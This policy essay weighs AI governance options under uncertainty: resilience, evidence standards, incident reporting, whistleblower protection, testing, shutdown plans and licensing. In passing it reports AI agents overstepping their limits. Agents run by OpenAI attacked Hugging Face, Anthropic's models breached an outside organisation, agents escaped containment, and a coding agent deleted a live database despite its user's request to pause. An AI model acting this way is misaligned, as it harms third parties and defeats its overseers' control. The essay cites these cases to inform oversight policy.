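
*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) is a RAND study that language models mostly drafted under the direction of human researchers. It offers a partial remedy by recommending concrete triggers for reassessing policy. Two of these are AI systems completing several-week software projects on their own and AI systems substantially automating more than half of AI research. Either would undermine plans that assume there is plenty of time.

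These triggers call only for a reassessment, so officials could do one and still take no action. A legislature could add a deadline, for example by requiring the agency to publish either a proposed rule or its reasons for not proposing one within 60 days of a trigger. Winter and Bullock recommend if-then rules for AI companies, and such a deadline would apply the same idea to the government.

### Reducing the damage without estimating probabilities

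A government can also prepare by building resilience, which means reducing society's vulnerabilities, stopping harm from spreading and keeping the ability to adapt. *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* (Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé, 2026), published on the OECD's AI policy site, recommends this approach and presents a short guide to it that three researchers wrote with support from Mila, an AI institute in Montreal. The guide concentrates on resilience because conventional risk assessment requires estimates of probability and severity that nobody can confidently make for many AI risks.

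Suppose a cyberattack that shuts down a hospital's computers would cost the hospital £5 million, or £500,000 if it had good backups. If the backups cost £200,000 a year, they are worth buying when the yearly chance of a shutdown is above about 4.4%, because 0.044 × £4.5 million is roughly £200,000. The hospital only needs to know whether the true probability is likely to be above that figure, not exactly what it is. It can also count shutdowns caused by ordinary criminals, floods and faulty updates, since the backups help with those too.

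Arguing from resilience helps show that a measure is useful, but it helps less in deciding how much to spend on it. Probabilities therefore matter again when money is short. A health ministry that can afford hospital backups or better screening of DNA orders, but not both, has to form some view of which danger is greater.

Jamie Bernardi and colleagues propose a similar approach in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024). They point out that controlling who develops and uses a dangerous ability becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and also blocks good uses. Society should therefore learn to avoid harmful uses, defend against them and remedy the damage. Against election manipulation, for example, a government might punish people who impersonate candidates, help voters check where a video came from, and set up a procedure for correcting false reports before polling day,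 so that each measure would still help if another failed.

Researchers at RAND (March 2026) proposed making resilience the central goal of AI policy, and compared the existing wait-and-see approach to governments' earlier failure to act on social media. Jackson (2026) adds an economic argument in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*. He expects accidents with AI to recur, as they do with other complex technologies, and measures success in the AI race by the gains minus the costs of accidents, misuse and disruption. In an invented example, a country that gains 10 a year from AI and loses 4 to accidents does worse than one that gains 8 and loses 1. A government that cares mainly about competition therefore has a reason to spend on safety.

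Resilience has a clear limit because a society can't recover from extinction or a permanent loss of control. Backups and public warnings may make some paths to these outcomes less likely, but a government that takes the danger seriously will also want to influence which systems companies build.

### Do AI risks call for extraordinary measures?

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, think governments should put resilience well ahead of restrictions on AI companies. They are known for calling AI a "normal technology", whose economic effects will spread gradually. The journalist Derek Thompson accepted this view of AI's effect on jobs but argued that the dangers of AI justify extraordinary government action. They replied to him in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute.

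They call a measure more extraordinary the more of three features it has: it restricts an activity because of harm that people expect but have not seen, it burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and it bypasses the normal lawmaking process. They accept that extraordinary measures may sometimes be right but ask for a stronger justification. A presidential order forbidding the release of any model that criminals might misuse would have all three features.

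Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that restrictions would delay the spread of dangerous AI abilities for long. Controls on nuclear weapons work, though at enormous cost, because enriched uranium is hard to obtain. AI has no comparable bottleneck, and they estimate that openly available models are only months behind the best. To keep a dangerous ability scarce, a government would have to control open-weight models, then ordinary access to commercial ones, and perhaps the movement of researchers. Kapoor and Narayanan ask supporters of restrictions to say how far they would go.

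They prefer computer security as a precedent. In the 1990s the US government tried to restrict encryption, which later became the basis of online banking and shopping. Programs that find software flaws far faster than any person have been freely available for years, and they have helped defenders because defenders know their own systems best. They admit that the transition was painful and that teenagers could knock major websites offline. This time they expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk, and they want governments to pay to defend them. They would also screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials to guard against biological attacks.

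This argument is persuasive for criminals and terrorists, but it fits the incidents of 2026 less well. OpenAI itself was running the agents that attacked Hugging Face, no outsider had misused them, and the harm had already happened. If Congress passed a law requiring developers to contain agents during tests, it would be quite ordinary by Kapoor and Narayanan's own criteria, because it would respond to demonstrated harm, place the burden on those responsible and follow the normal process.

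They also say governments have neglected resilience because it requires legislators, agencies, local authorities and companies to cooperate for years. The US government does this badly, whereas a president can restrict a company with one order. They see transparency, audits and legal protection for safety researchers as common ground with people who consider AI abnormal, but they see no concrete federal action on any of these. The LessWrong essay *AI Is Not Normal Technology* calls their view of AI deeply wrong but says their policy conclusions may be correct.

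### Can a demand for evidence become an excuse for delay?

In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (*Science*, July 2025), Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University and colleagues, including Narayanan and Dawn Song, argued that AI policy should help to produce evidence as well as follow it. Governments would encourage companies to test models before release and disclose more about their safety practices. Governments would also monitor harm after release and protect outside researchers who look for flaws in good faith.

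Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell had warned a few months earlier, in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, that a high standard of proof can lead governments to neglect certain risks. Tobacco companies in the 1960s and fossil fuel companies in the 1980s called for more evidence to delay regulation. Evidence about AI also accumulates unevenly, because researchers can study familiar and easily measured harms more readily than new ones, and companies decide how much outsiders learn about their models.

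In practice, the two groups want many of the same things. Casper and his co-authors list 15 goals for regulation that would make risks easier to study, including incident reporting, outside assessments and whistleblower protection. The main difference is that Bommasani and colleagues worry about policy based on hype rather than scientific understanding, while Casper and his co-authors worry about letting opponents of regulation decide how much evidence is enough.

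A legislator who waits for proof that AI agents escape before requiring companies to report escapes may never see that proof, because it is in the companies' own records. Something close to this happened in the spring of 2026, when Anthropic's models had already breached an outside organisation and the public did not know.

A sensible standard of proof would therefore depend on how much of a burden a measure imposes and how easily the government can reverse it. A plausible concern is enough to justify a reporting duty, but banning a useful product requires much stronger evidence. This rule doesn't help if the first solid evidence would be the catastrophe itself, because requiring conclusive proof then amounts to deciding not to act.

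### Ranking by breadth of harm and time

Even cheap measures take up officials' time, so a government needs some way to rank them. A useful starting point is *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) from the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing. Zeng Yi of Renmin University and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge led the project, which leaves out military uses of AI. The paper sorts situations by urgency and by how widespread, lasting and reversible the harm could be. The table gives the recommended response to each combination, with examples.

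| | Harm limited or easy to correct | Harm widespread or hard to reverse |
|---|---|---|
| **Urgent** | Respond quickly and stop the harm from spreading (fraud with cloned voices) | Test before release and keep the means to intervene (models that can attack power grids) |
| **Less urgent** | Manage routinely and review from time to time (errors in an office assistant) | Monitor for years and adjust early (pupils who rely on AI tutors) |

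An experiment with AI tutors shows why slow harm needs its own response. Among nearly 1,000 high school students, those given an AI tool that could provide direct answers did better on practice work, but after losing access to it they scored about 17% lower in exams than students who had never used AI. No single lesson was an emergency, and a school that looked only at homework would have thought the tool was a success.

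A situation can also move from one box to another. In July 2025 an AI coding agent deleted a company's live database after its user had asked for a pause on changes. The damage was limited to one business, but the same mistake by an agent with access to a national payment system would belong in the top-right box.

The World Internet Conference judges urgency by how often harm already occurs, how fast it spreads and how much time remains to intervene. A risk can be urgent by one of these factors and not by another. Nobody is known to have caused an epidemic with AI's help, but if somebody tried, there would be very little time to intervene. The time remaining is the most useful factor for choosing measures, because a government can compare it with the time each measure takes to set up.

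Suppose officials expect AI to gain a dangerous ability in two years. A team of expert testers takes 18 months to recruit and train, while an incident reporting system takes three months to set up. Officials can delay hiring by at most six months, but they can delay the reporting system by up to 21. If they can do only one thing this month, they should advertise for testers. Winter and Bullock's fourth assumption therefore affects the ranking, since slow measures have to start early even when the harm is some way off. The reporting system may still deserve an early start because its reports would improve the two-year estimate.

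### Five measures

A no-regret measure should be acceptable to people who expect very different things from AI. Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI to resemble earlier technologies. Winter and Bullock are preparing for a possible second industrial revolution. The mathematician Häggström wants development to stop. The table applies this test to five measures.

| Measure | Where it helps most | Cost if the danger was exaggerated | No-regret? |
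|---|---|---|---|
| **Incident reporting** | All four situations | Staff time | Yes, if limited to serious incidents and near misses |
| **Whistleblower protection** | Widespread harm that insiders notice first | Some weak lawsuits and leaked secrets | Yes, with a secure office to receive reports |
| **Independent testing** | Urgent, widespread harm | Staff time; delay if a release must wait | Yes, if the results inform decisions but don't block a release |
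| **Emergency plans** | Urgent, widespread harm | Staff time for planning and exercises | Yes for plans, no for new emergency powers |
| **Licensing** | Urgent, widespread harm | Useful products delayed or abandoned | No |

These verdicts depend on the view that the information gained justifies a modest legal duty. Adam Thierer, a libertarian writer who favours "permissionless innovation", would limit the government to enforcing existing laws and encouraging voluntary standards. He could accept voluntary versions of most of these measures, but not new duties to report or disclose.

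Incident reporting is the easiest measure to justify, but it is still uncommon. In its survey of 24 countries, based on public information up to August 2026, the World Internet Conference found reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses in only six. The alternative is to count news stories, as an OECD monitor does. It recorded about 2,700 AI incidents and hazards in 2024 and about 4,600 in 2025, but nobody can tell how much of the rise comes from more harm rather than more journalists writing about AI. A reporting duty would give better figures as long as officials limit what must be reported, because an office that can investigate 200 cases a year would learn little from 20,000 reports of chatbots giving wrong answers.

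Whistleblower protection imposes almost no burden until an employee has something to report. California already protects workers who disclose a breach of the law, and SB 53 extends this to catastrophic risks, but only for employees whose job is to assess or manage them. An engineer on a product team who came across records of an escaped agent might not be covered. Winter and Bullock support Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would cover reports of substantial and specific dangers even where nobody had broken a law. They observe that a company could probably have legally released a model with the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos without warning. Since August 2026, EU law has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act, but generally not those who report dangers the act doesn't cover.

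Independent testing can go ahead before the risks are agreed, but on a narrower set of assumptions. Kapoor and Narayanan support audits and consider voluntary testing before release a mild intervention, since it could give defenders time to prepare. Winter and Bullock want more testing, and Häggström could accept it while considering it far too little. All of them would have to assume that the tests are good. A poor test that reassures everyone can be worse than none, so testers should publish their methods and say what they did not examine. If a bad result automatically stops a release, testing amounts to licensing and needs the same stronger justification.

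### Planning for an emergency

Governments already plan for events whose probability they can't agree on. Sarma and colleagues compare AI with a war over Taiwan, which defence planners prepare for without first settling how likely it is. They recommend that agencies develop responses to several possible futures, including one in which AI advances much faster than expected.

A plan for an AI emergency should address the damage that the response itself may do. If attackers discovered how to take control of every agent built on a popular model, the government could ask the developer to switch the model off. That would stop the attack, but it might also stop fraud checks at several banks and patient scheduling at hundreds of hospitals. The Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system, warned in 2025 that many institutions may depend on the same few suppliers of chips,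 cloud services and models. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) argue in *Load-Bearing* that American infrastructure operators are adopting AI faster than anyone can protect against the risks.

A useful plan for shutting down AI systems would name the official who may ask for a shutdown, list the services that would fail and give each of them a way to continue. A hospital might need paper forms and enough staff who remember how to schedule operations without the software. The government can check the plan by having one hospital turn off its AI systems for an afternoon. Finding that patients wait three hours longer would help planners even if no attack ever came. Some preparation has to involve other countries, but only seven of the 24 countries that the World Internet Conference examined had stable arrangements for warning each other, sharing cases and holding joint exercises.

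The power to order a shutdown differs from a plan for one. The power could save lives in an emergency, but a government could also use it to threaten a company during a contract dispute. Kapoor and Narayanan would object to it on principle, and Winter and Bullock deliberately leave such powers out, so it can't count as a no-regret measure. A legislature that wants it anyway could require a court to confirm each order within a few days.

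### Licensing

Under a licensing system, a developer needs permission before it trains or releases a powerful model. Häggström considers this close to the minimum needed. Kapoor and Narayanan think it would turn into permanent control over what people may build and publish, and Winter and Bullock reject a system that approves only models already proven safe. If the danger is small, licensing deprives society of useful products and gives large companies an advantage over competitors that can't afford to apply.

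Licensing fails the no-regret test but may still be the right policy. A burdensome rule can be worth having even when the hazard is probably not real, as the worked example of waiting and monitoring showed. But supporters of licensing have to persuade others that the danger is large enough to justify it and that officials can recognise a dangerous model.

Officials could investigate the second point now by drafting the conditions for a licence and applying them, as an exercise, to several models already on the market. If two teams of testers reached opposite decisions about the same model, the government would have a strong reason to improve its tests before asking anyone to apply for a licence.
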